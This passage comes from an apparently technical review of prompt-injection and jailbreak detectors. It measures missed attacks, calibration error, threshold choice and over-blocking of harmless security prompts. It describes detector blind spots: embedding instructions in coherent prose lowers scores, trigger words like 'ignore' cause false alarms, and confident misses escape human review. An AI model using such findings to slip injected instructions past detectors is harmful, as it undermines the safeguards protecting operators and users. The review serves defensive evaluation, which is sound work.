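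Severity stayed between 0.990 and 0.999 in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and attack type. Biswas did not calculate it for the twelfth, in which the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed only four jailbreaks. The scores of the missed attacks therefore hardly changed, even though the detectors' miss rates varied greatly.

Much of this constancy follows from the thresholds. A missed attack scores below t, so its severity must be above 1 − t. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a threshold of 0.004, so its severity had to lie between 0.996 and 1 whatever the attacks. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that missed attacks scored 0.001 to 0.007 on average, between one thirtieth and half of the detector's threshold. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the average was about half the threshold, which is only weak evidence that its misses were not borderline.

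A higher threshold gives a fairer test. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used the common default of 0.5 on 41,981 attacks, so severity could have been as low as 0.5. It tested both Prompt Guard 2 models, GPT-5.5 as a judge, and Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to produce calibrated probabilities. The severities below are one minus the average scores it reports.

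| Detector | Attacks missed | Average score of missed attacks | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 93.2% | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 90.8% | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 17.1% | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| Jev | 64.9% | 0.163 | 0.837 |

Both Prompt Guard 2 models still scored their missed attacks close to zero, so very low thresholds don't fully explain their confident misses. But the figures for Jev show that the severity of misses can differ between detectors when the threshold is high enough to allow a range of scores below it.

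Severity is also reliable only if the labels are right. In an earlier version of the experiment, Biswas counted all of BIPIA's injected instructions as attacks, including harmless tasks such as recommending a book. Severity was again close to 0.99, although the injected documents scored about the same as the clean ones. Biswas then removed the harmless tasks, because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. Lan and colleagues don't mention removing such tasks, and 86% of their attacks came from BIPIA, so some of the misses in the table may be harmless tasks.

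Missed attacks score so low partly because of how classifiers are usually trained. Training pushes the scores of harmless examples towards 0 and those of attacks towards 1, but it doesn't teach the detector to give unfamiliar texts a middling score. An attack with none of the features the detector has learned to associate with attacks therefore scores about the same as an ordinary harmless text. A score near 0 may mean only that the detector found none of these features, so it is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

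### Rescaling the scores

Developers often correct overconfident scores by temperature scaling. Let z = a − h, the difference between the network's outputs for "attack" and "harmless". The corrected score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the temperature T using a separate set of labelled texts. A value above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 5, for example, a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.285.

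Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 0.5. When Lan and colleagues applied it to the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the average score of the missed attacks rose from 0.011 to 0.287 and severity fell from 0.989 to 0.713, but the model still missed the same 39,119 attacks. A developer could therefore report a much better severity after a change that can protect users only if the operator also uses the new scores differently. Severity is useful for judging how far to trust a detector's scores as they stand, but only alongside the false-negative rate.

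### Harmful wording and injected instructions

To find out what the detectors respond to, Biswas varied the wording of the instruction and its position. The wording was either harmful or a harmless-sounding hijack, and the instruction appeared either alone as a prompt or embedded in a document. The instructions and the host documents stayed the same throughout.

A detector of indirect injections should score an instruction higher when it is embedded in content such as an email than when the user gives it directly. A user's request for a translation is ordinary, but the same sentence inside an email is someone else's attempt to direct the assistant. A detector that responds mainly to harmful wording would score an instruction about the same in both positions, and would score harmless-sounding instructions much lower than harmful-sounding ones.

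| Average score | Harmful, alone | Harmful, embedded | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model fits the second description well. Its average score for harmful instructions was at least 14 times its score for harmless-sounding ones in the same position. Embedding made much less difference. Across the three detectors, embedding lowered the average score in five of the six comparisons and raised it only from 0.001 to 0.005 in the sixth.

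ProtectAI's detector behaved differently. When the instructions stood alone, it scored the harmless-sounding ones more than twice as high as the harmful ones, so it cannot be responding mainly to harmful wording. Embedding the harmless-sounding instructions cut their score from 0.523 to 0.070. All three detectors gave embedded harmful instructions a higher average score than embedded harmless-sounding ones, but the difference was small for ProtectAI's.

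The embedded texts were also longer, which could have lowered the scores. To check this, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with either coherent prose or meaningless filler of the same length. With 600 characters of surrounding text, ProtectAI's detector gave an average score of 0.007 in the prose and 0.600 in the filler, so coherence mattered far more than length. This would be expected if the detector had learned to treat ordinary prose as a sign of harmlessness, although Biswas did not examine its training data. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored the instructions near zero throughout.

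The detectors respond strongly to openly suspicious language. When Biswas added a sentence full of commands to about 210 attacks, the miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and from 68.1% to 18.6% for ProtectAI's detector. The attacks had not otherwise changed, so the detectors were reacting to the vocabulary of the added sentence.

Detectors may simply miss an instruction at the end of a document because the input was cut off before it. Biswas cut off every input at the detectors' limit of 512 tokens. Biswas reports that no indirect input was longer than 206 tokens, which would rule out this explanation, but the reported median of 19 is surprisingly short for an email with an instruction added. The check covered 250 inputs, although there were only 210 injected documents. Liu counts 250 attack strings in BIPIA, so the check may have measured the instructions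 without their documents. The comparison of prose and filler avoids this problem because 600 characters are normally far fewer than 512 tokens.

The averages in the table can mislead because a minority of high scores can raise them. ProtectAI's detector gave embedded harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.070, well above its threshold of 0.028, yet it missed 69.3% of the hijacks in the main test. Every document in the experiment contained an instruction, so the results cannot show whether adding one raises a document's score.

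In the main test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an AUC of 0.625 on hijacks, so injected documents scored higher than clean ones somewhat more often than not. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.424, so clean documents scored higher more often than not. Biswas designed the wording experiment after seeing the main results, labels it exploratory, and recommends repeating it on other detectors and datasets.

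Prompt Guard 2 may miss some attacks because Meta defines "malicious" narrowly. A request to answer in another language need not contain an explicit override, so a low score for it may be correct under the training labels. The operator is exposed whether the miss comes from the label definition or from a model error, but if the definition is the cause, the developer would have to change it as well as add examples.

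### How pooled calibration error hides missed attacks

The usual summary of how far a detector's scores depart from the actual frequency of attacks is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts all N texts into bins by score and compares two numbers in each bin b, the average score cᵦ and the share of attacks aᵦ:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) |cᵦ − aᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of texts in the bin. The error is pooled when the bins contain both attacks and harmless texts.

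Biswas proves that missed attacks can have almost no effect on the pooled error. Suppose a detector misses m attacks and gives each a score of at most e. The severity must then be at least 1 − e. To see how much these attacks add to the pooled error, imagine relabelling them as harmless:

1. If bin b contains mᵦ of the missed attacks, relabelling them lowers its share of attacks by mᵦ/nᵦ and leaves its average score unchanged.
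2. The gap between the two therefore changes by at most mᵦ/nᵦ.
3. The bin has a weight of nᵦ/N, so its contribution to the ECE changes by at most mᵦ/N.
4. Adding up all the bins gives a total change of at most m/N.

If a detector gives 100 missed attacks a score of 0.01 each in a test of 100,000 texts, their severity is 0.99, but they add at most 0.001 to the pooled error. If all the other texts are harmless and score 0, the bin's average score is 0.00001 and its share of attacks is 0.001, so the pooled error is 0.00099. Doubling the number of harmless texts would roughly halve this error, but the detector would still miss the same 100 attacks, with the same scores.

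The clearest measured case is the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, tested on the 60 harmful indirect injections and 778 harmless documents. Its pooled error was 0.062, which Biswas says would pass a standard calibration audit, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The pooled error averaged 0.146 and the attack-only error averaged 0.915 across the six combinations of the three detectors with the two kinds of indirect injection.

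A detector that gave every text a score of 0 would miss every attack, and its pooled error would equal the share of attacks in the test. That share was 0.072 for the harmful injections and 0.162 for the hijacks. On the hijacks, both Prompt Guard 2 models had a pooled error of 0.159, only 0.003 lower than that detector would have. These pooled errors look small mainly because the tests contained few attacks.

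The reverse happens when most of the texts are attacks. In the test by Lan and colleagues, 88% of the texts were attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a pooled error of 0.821. The same detector can therefore look well or badly calibrated, depending largely on the share of attacks among the texts.

The attack-only error also has a problem, because it is one minus the average score of all the attacks, including those the detector caught. An error of 0.907 means that the 60 attacks had an average score of 0.093. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, with its very low threshold, caught 47 of them, so the 0.907 reflects low scores on attacks in general more than the 13 misses.

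A detector can be well calibrated and still have a high attack-only error. Suppose one text in 1,000 is an attack and a detector gives every text a score of 0.001. Its scores match the frequency of attacks, so its pooled error is 0, but its attack-only error is 0.999. The detector is useless because it ranks attacks no higher than harmless texts. An operator therefore needs to measure both calibration and detection.

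Martin-Maroto (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, shows a similar weakness in ECE, which can stay small even when the risk from overconfidence is arbitrarily large. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers of harmful content and found that they tended to be overconfident. On requests altered by jailbreak methods, one classifier had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. This shows that accurate verdicts can come with unreliable scores, although this ECE compares confidence in the predicted label with accuracy and so is not directly comparable with the errors above.

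*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports another measure alongside ECE, the share of test examples that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Unlike severity, this rate falls when a model makes fewer confident mistakes. But it counts both missed attacks and false alarms, so a detector that misses almost every attack can still have a low rate if the test contains few attacks.

### Bad ranking and badly placed thresholds

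A detector that gives attacks and harmless texts similar scores has a ranking problem, which no threshold can solve. If a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts but its threshold was set on a different kind of text, the operator may only need to move the threshold. Biswas tried this by resetting each threshold so that the detector blocked 1% of the harmless emails and tables.

| Detector and attacks | Missed at the original threshold | Missed after resetting |
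|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, harmful | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI, hijack | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger, harmful | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger, hijack | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller, hijack | 96.7% | 100.0% |

Resetting the thresholds made the detectors miss more attacks. At the original thresholds, they had blocked far more than 1% of the harmless documents (39.7% for ProtectAI's detector), so meeting the 1% limit required higher thresholds. ProtectAI's detector needed a threshold that rounds to 1.000, because it gave some harmless documents almost the highest possible score. Liu also found that this detector ranked BIPIA texts badly, with an AUC of 0.32 and recall of 0.7% at a 1% false-positive rate.

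The threshold depends heavily on which harmless texts are used to set it. Biswas applied the same 1% rule to four collections of these texts to set thresholds for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, then tested the model with each threshold on the harmful indirect injections. The model missed 21.7% of them with the threshold from the direct prompts, 68.3% with the one from emails and tables, 85.0% with the one from the harmless half of the jailbreak dataset, and 100% with the one from harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks.

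*Gate AI* includes a test for this problem. It finds a separate threshold for each source, so that every source has the same false-positive rate, then measures how far these thresholds spread around the single one used for all sources. If the spread is wide, an operator can expect the single threshold to be too strict for some texts and too lenient for others.

The misses by Qwen2.5-7B, the language-model judge in Biswas's study, look more like the result of a badly placed threshold. The judge ranked hijacks above harmless documents with an AUC of 0.909, far better than the three classifiers. But at the threshold chosen on direct prompts, it missed 80.5% of the hijacks, and its misses had a severity of 1.000 after rounding. It blocked only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a threshold that blocked more documents could still have met the 1% target.

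A detector can rank attacks above harmless documents and still have a high false-negative rate. Suppose every harmless document scores 0.0001, every attack scores 0.001, and the threshold is 0.02. The AUC is 1 because every attack scores higher than every harmless document, but the detector misses all the attacks because their scores are below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.0005 would correct every error.

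Biswas concludes that the judge fails purely because of its threshold, but does not report its false-negative rate after resetting the threshold. The judge caught 19.5% of hijacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Given that result and its AUC of 0.909, it could catch anywhere from 19.5% to about 92% of hijacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Results for similar judges suggest moving the threshold may not be enough. Liu used the same Qwen model with a different question and a broader set of BIPIA attacks, and chose the threshold on the test texts themselves. The judge had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 14.9% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The GPT-5.5 judge tested by Lan and colleagues had an AUC of 0.897 and caught 8.4%. In both tests, a small share of harmless texts scored as high as most of the attacks, which can happen even when the AUC is good.

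Thresholds are also hard to set when scores cluster at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a content guard that reasons before giving its verdict were at 0 or 1. If many harmless and harmful inputs share the same score, a threshold passes or blocks all of them together. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

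### Sending uncertain texts to a reviewer

Operators sometimes let a detector handle the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a reviewer. Biswas argues that the review helps least with confident misses, because an attack that scores near zero looks like a clear case of harmless text.

Lan and colleagues tested such a system with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. They sent it the texts the detector was least certain about, adding more until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks. With the larger Prompt Guard 2 model as the detector, they had to send 91.9% of all texts. The system then also blocked 40.6% of the harmless texts, partly because they had set the reviewer to put catching attacks above almost everything else.

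The unusual mix of texts explains much of the 91.9%. The detector alone missed 39,119 attacks among the 47,611 test texts, so even a rule that picked out its misses perfectly would have had to send about 81% of the texts to the reviewer. In ordinary traffic, with far fewer attacks, the share could be much lower. But to get the misses reviewed, the system also had to send more than half of the texts that the detector had classified correctly, which supports Biswas's argument.

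Another approach is to estimate the chance of an error with a separate model instead of relying on the detector's own confidence. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guardrail's decision is correct. On new datasets, these models were good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones, but even the best-calibrated combination had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206. An operator could use such a model to decide which texts a reviewer should check first, but could not rely on its estimate of the probability that a particular decision is wrong.

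## What extra training examples repair and what they cost

Developers can retrain a detector on examples of the attacks it misses or of the harmless texts it wrongly blocks. Both repairs work well on texts that closely resemble the added examples, but less reliably on others. They can also make the detector worse at something the developer did not test.

### How PIDS-Bench is built

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure missed attacks and false alarms separately, on familiar and unfamiliar texts. The main collection has 35,000 English prompts: 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. About half of the attacks come from three public datasets, and the language model GPT-4o-mini produced the rest by paraphrasing existing attacks. Most of the harmless prompts come from four public collections of instructions and conversations, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote all of them.

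Paraphrases can inflate test results, because a detector can do well on one version of an attack by remembering another from its training set. Shire and Kim therefore kept all the paraphrases and disguised versions of an example in the same part of the collection. They also froze the files and published a checksum for each, a short code that changes if the file does, so that later researchers can confirm they are using the same texts.

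Five further test sets each put a different kind of stress on a detector.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 attacks with disguised characters |
| Domain shift | 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts from medicine, law, finance and code |
| Hard harmless prompts | 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
| Structural shift | 1,998 prompts, half of them attacks, in unusual formats |
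| Balanced attack types | 1,097 attacks of six types and 1,200 harmless prompts |

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main collection: the word-count classifier with logistic regression described earlier, and fine-tuned versions of two pre-trained encoders, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. They trained each detector five times with different random seeds, and the results below are averages over these runs at a threshold of 0.5, unless stated otherwise. On the ordinary test set, the F1 scores were 0.966 for word counts, 0.983 for DistilBERT and 0.988 for DeBERTa. The test set is somewhat too easy, since DeBERTa scored 0.997 on the part that GPT-4o-mini had generated from templates and 0.983 on the rest.

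### Known disguises and an unfamiliar subject

The obfuscated attacks contain look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. Recall on these 405 attacks was 0.965 for word counts, 0.987 for DeBERTa and 0.988 for DistilBERT, which missed about five.

All three kinds of disguise also occur in the training set, so the high recall shows that the detectors can handle changes they have already seen. Shire and Kim do not claim that it extends to new ones. It is also unclear whether the disguised training examples were necessary, because the detectors were not compared with ones trained without them. ProtectAI's detector, which was not trained on this benchmark, caught 90.6% of the same attacks, so many may have been recognisable from their unaltered parts. Leaving one kind of disguise out of training and testing on it would answer both questions.

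The domain-shift test better shows how the detectors perform outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote new attacks in the vocabulary of each field. DistilBERT caught over 99% of them in medicine, law and finance, but only 43.5% in code. The word-count classifier caught 91.6% of the same code attacks, so they contained recognisable words. DistilBERT must have relied on something else that was missing or misleading in the code attacks.

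DistilBERT's recall on code also had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the five training runs, even though the training data was the same each time. The data evidently did not determine how DistilBERT should classify attacks in code, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

DistilBERT and the word-count classifier had the opposite problem with legal texts. They caught nearly all the attacks, but each blocked about 25% of the harmless texts, compared with about 1% of the harmless financial ones. To fix both weaknesses, a developer would need to add attacks to the code training examples and harmless texts to the legal ones. DistilBERT's overall F1 of 0.889 on the four domains doesn't show these differences.

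Shire and Kim did not retrain the detectors on code attacks, but *Rapid Response* (2024) gives some support for adding attacks to the training data as they appear. In its experiments, training a guard model on a few examples of observed jailbreaks substantially reduced the success rate of those jailbreaks and of others unlike the examples. The system also refused a modestly larger share of harmless queries. A single round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) argues for continuous learning because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and ordinary users' requests change too.

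### Over-defence on prompts about security

Of the 1,472 hard harmless prompts, Shire and Kim selected 872 from three public collections because they concerned security, instructions, prompt design or similar topics. The other 600 were written for the benchmark to resemble attacks without containing one, and include security lessons, role-play and technical documentation. In an audit of 200 prompts from the full set, two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases, although both worked on the project.

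| Share of harmless prompts blocked | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Security-related, from public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Curated to resemble attacks | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa has an F1 of 0.988 but still blocks almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. This problem doesn't show up on the ordinary test set because it contains few such prompts.

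Detectors block some harmless prompts partly because of the words they contain. The keyword rule that Shire and Kim used for comparison caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test set but blocked 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. The word-count classifier gives high weights to words such as "tool", "disregard", "system" and "instructions". It gave a score of 0.850 to a request for help writing instructions that would make a legal research tool harder to hijack.

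Sentence form also matters. Among the prompts from public collections, DeBERTa blocked 59.1% of those with an explicit instruction, such as to adopt a persona or run a script, and 24.7% of the others. Block rates also differed between collections in a way that sentence form did not explain. DeBERTa blocked 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. The training set contained rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS, so familiarity may have lowered the rates for those two. It can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly had a lower rate than OpenAssistant despite supplying fewer training prompts.

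The rewriting may have created a shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless training prompt, while the LMSYS prompts in the test keep their original wording. A detector that had learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of harmlessness would do well on the ordinary test set and badly on LMSYS. The experiments do not separate this possible effect from the effects of other differences between the collections.

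Unusual formatting is also associated with high false-positive rates. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts from the hard set in JSON, a format that tools often use for their output, DeBERTa blocked 71.9% of them. When they added an official-sounding opening, it blocked 91.8%.

The false-positive rate in a real application depends on how common such prompts are, so none of these percentages predicts it. Suppose DeBERTa blocks 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts and 1.2% of all other harmless prompts. If 0.5% of a general chatbot's harmless traffic is about security, the overall rate is about 1.4%. If the share is 20%, as it might be in a support tool for software developers, the rate is about 7%.

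### Why a higher threshold is not enough

Shire and Kim tried thresholds between 0 and 1 in small steps, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. No detector had such a threshold in any training run. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

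In one DeBERTa training run, 32.1% of the hard harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, and 62.8% scored 0.1 or less. A threshold high enough to let the first group through would also miss many attacks. Biswas found the opposite error in other detectors, which confidently scored some attacks as harmless. An operator who reviews only middling scores would overlook both kinds of error.

The result depends on requiring a high F1. DistilBERT could lower its false-positive rate on the whole hard set to 10%, but its recall on the ordinary test set would then be at most 78.9%. Even this requires using the hard set's labels to choose the threshold, which a real operator could not do.

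### Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Since the threshold could not solve the problem, Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble attacks, to the training data and retrained both encoders with everything else unchanged. The hard negatives were curated prompts containing security-related language, and none appeared in the test sets.

| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
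|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts blocked | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts from public collections blocked | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on the ordinary test set | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on the domain-shift set | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The new examples almost eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts. On prompts from public collections, DeBERTa improved by 0.4 points, which is well within random variation, and DistilBERT improved by 7 points, which was not statistically significant across the five training runs. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the combined set fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would think the problem was half solved.

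Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 curated hard negatives, but the false-positive rate on prompts from public collections showed no downward trend. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the style or subject matter of the curated prompts, much as Fomin's probes could identify which dataset a text came from. Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives from public collections and leave open whether those would work better.

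Retraining with the extra examples slightly lowered F1 on the domain-shift set, by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT, while F1 on the ordinary test set stayed about the same. The results do not show whether the retrained detectors missed more attacks in the new domains or blocked more harmless texts.

### Trigger words and NotInject

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, studied false alarms caused by trigger words, such as "ignore", that are common in attacks but also have innocent uses. They found candidates by comparing word frequencies in attacks and harmless texts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 harmless prompts, a third each with one, two and three trigger words.

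| Detector | NotInject prompts blocked | Other harmless texts blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 8.5% |
| ProtectAI | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |

The detectors at the top of the table miss few attacks because they block almost everything. Llama Guard 3 raises hardly any false alarms on NotInject but misses most attacks. A test made up only of harmless prompts cannot reveal those misses, because a detector that never blocks anything would get a perfect score.

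The figures for Prompt Guard may exaggerate its weakness. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptShield* that Prompt Guard applied its "injection" label, which Meta later dropped, even to an ordinary greeting. When they counted only the "jailbreak" label, Prompt Guard blocked 2.9% of the harmless texts in their test.

Some newer guard models do much better on NotInject, though several of them are designed to detect harmful content rather than injections. More trigger words can still lead to more blocked prompts. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, the Granite guard model blocked 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

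To build a detector with fewer such errors, Li and Liu first trained DeBERTa on 20 public datasets. Some formats, such as emails and tables, were rare among the attacks, so they generated 435 more attacks in 17 formats. They then tested the trained detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token is not an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included.

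| Training data | NotInject prompts blocked | Other harmless texts blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| With 435 attacks added | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| With 1,000 harmless sentences also added | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Adding attacks to the training data made the detector miss fewer attacks but block many more prompts with trigger words. Adding the harmless sentences reversed that side effect without increasing the miss rate. But when Li and Liu continued training the existing detector on the new sentences instead of retraining it from scratch, it still blocked 31.9% of NotInject.

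The gain on NotInject is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself, but the same language model wrote the new training sentences and the test prompts, following the same instructions and using one to three chosen words in each. The result may therefore resemble the near-perfect repair of curated prompts in PIDS-Bench. The fall from 18.6% to 14.3% on other harmless texts is better evidence, because those texts came from two separate benchmarks.

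Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained on part of NotInject. Their word-based detector, trained on attacks from LLMail and BIPIA, had blocked 65.2% of NotInject prompts. After the retraining, it blocked only 0.6% of the held-out ones, while its F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730. Changing the threshold reduced detection more. When they raised one detector's threshold until it blocked only about 5% of NotInject, it caught just 36.9% of BIPIA attacks.

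### Pairing each attack with harmless counterparts

Curated hard negatives share a topic or vocabulary with attacks, but a detector can still tell them apart by style. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, matched the harmless examples to the attacks more closely. They trained activation probes for simulated agents in AgentDojo, using six open language models.

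For each attack in one common format, they added a clean twin, which is the same point in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike, which keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the malicious request with a harmless notice. They also added other harmless points from attack-free runs and copies of the attacks without the formatting. The table compares classifiers of the same type trained before and after these additions, using medians over the six models at a threshold of 0.5.

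| Share of texts flagged | Familiar applications, before | After | New applications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The repair carried over to applications missing from the probes' training data. It also reduced false alarms on instructions addressed to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, although the training data contained no such instructions. It was less complete for harmless notices in two other attack formats, where the share flagged fell from 92% to 49% in applications included in that data.

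Adding each kind of counterpart to the training data mainly reduced false alarms on that kind. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut the false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but 37% of twins still set off an alarm. With both added, the rates were 16% on twins and 9% on look-alikes. False alarms on look-alikes also fell from 81% to 4% for a word-count classifier given only the tool output.

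In new applications, however, the retrained probes missed 42% of the attacks without special formatting, up from 11% (last row of the table). Some of this increase occurred because the retrained probes gave lower scores in general. They still ranked these attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for conventionally trained probes, so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks.

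These results make closely matched examples look more promising than the curated ones in PIDS-Bench. But all the applications belong to AgentDojo, so they share a simulated environment and the same attack formats. The experiment does not show whether matched examples would reduce false alarms on prompts from other sources, such as LMSYS.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means in practice

How much over-defence an operator can tolerate depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

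precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an application receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs. Even if it catches every attack, fewer than one in ten of the inputs it blocks are attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate of attacks, here 0.1%.

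Shire and Kim applied the same reasoning to their own detectors. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only 7.0% of DeBERTa's alarms and 3.8% of DistilBERT's would be genuine, even though both models scored above 0.98 F1 on the ordinary test set.

Jacob and colleagues therefore built a benchmark and a detector, both called PromptShield, to work at very low false-positive rates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The test and training texts came from different datasets and used different phrases to introduce the injected instructions. The table applies the measured recall to the hypothetical million inputs.

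| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alarms, but the detector then misses about 350 attacks instead of 50. The real figures would probably be somewhat worse, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used the validation set.

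PromptShield's performance depends on its model as well as its training data. When Jacob and colleagues trained DeBERTa on the same examples, its recall was 43.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.05% rate, recall was zero because no usable threshold was strict enough. A developer who trains a small, fast detector on the same data is therefore unlikely to match the larger model's results.

The benefit of more data of the same kind also levelled off. At a 1% false-positive rate, the large model's recall rose from 62.0% with 1,000 training examples to 89.6% with 5,000 and 94.8% with 20,000. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, recall rose from 20.9% to 50.7%, then fell to 47.5%.

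### The cost of covering more kinds of harmless text

A company serving a language model to many customers may want one detector for all their traffic. Much of that traffic is ordinary chatbot conversation, which Jacob and colleagues treat as free of injections because users have little reason to attack themselves. The rest comes from applications that combine a developer's instructions with outside data, where injections are a real danger.

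To measure the effect of conversations in the training data, Jacob and colleagues trained one version of PromptShield with them and one without. They set the thresholds on application data, so both versions had the same false-positive rate on that data.

| Harmless application texts blocked | Conversations blocked, without → with | Attacks caught, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.15% → 1.61% | 96.2% → 95.4% |
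| 0.1% | 0.38% → 0.18% | 75.1% → 65.6% |
| 0.05% | 0.32% → 0.06% | 70.9% → 53.7% |

At a 0.05% false-positive rate, adding conversations to the training data lowers recall on application data by 17 points, so the detector misses about 170 more of every 1,000 attacks on applications. It also prevents about 2,600 false alarms per million conversations. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the added conversations do not greatly affect performance on application data, which is a fair description at a 1% false-positive rate. They recommend the broader training for a general-purpose detector, but a developer who protects a single application would do better to leave the conversations out.

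## What tests of released detectors found

Developers who do not want to train their own detector can download one or pay for a hosted service. The makers' own tests of these products often give very different results from outside tests, and two outside tests of the same product often differ widely too.

### The detectors of 2024

The detectors available in 2024 included version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, version 1 of Meta's Prompt Guard, and Microsoft's hosted service, Azure Prompt Shields.

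ProtectAI v2 is a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier that labels a text either safe or an injection. ProtectAI published test results in the model card, but Shire and Kim object that the results come from a private test set, so nobody outside the company can check them. The first Prompt Guard had an excellent AUC on Meta's own test but, as described earlier, caught only about a fifth of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

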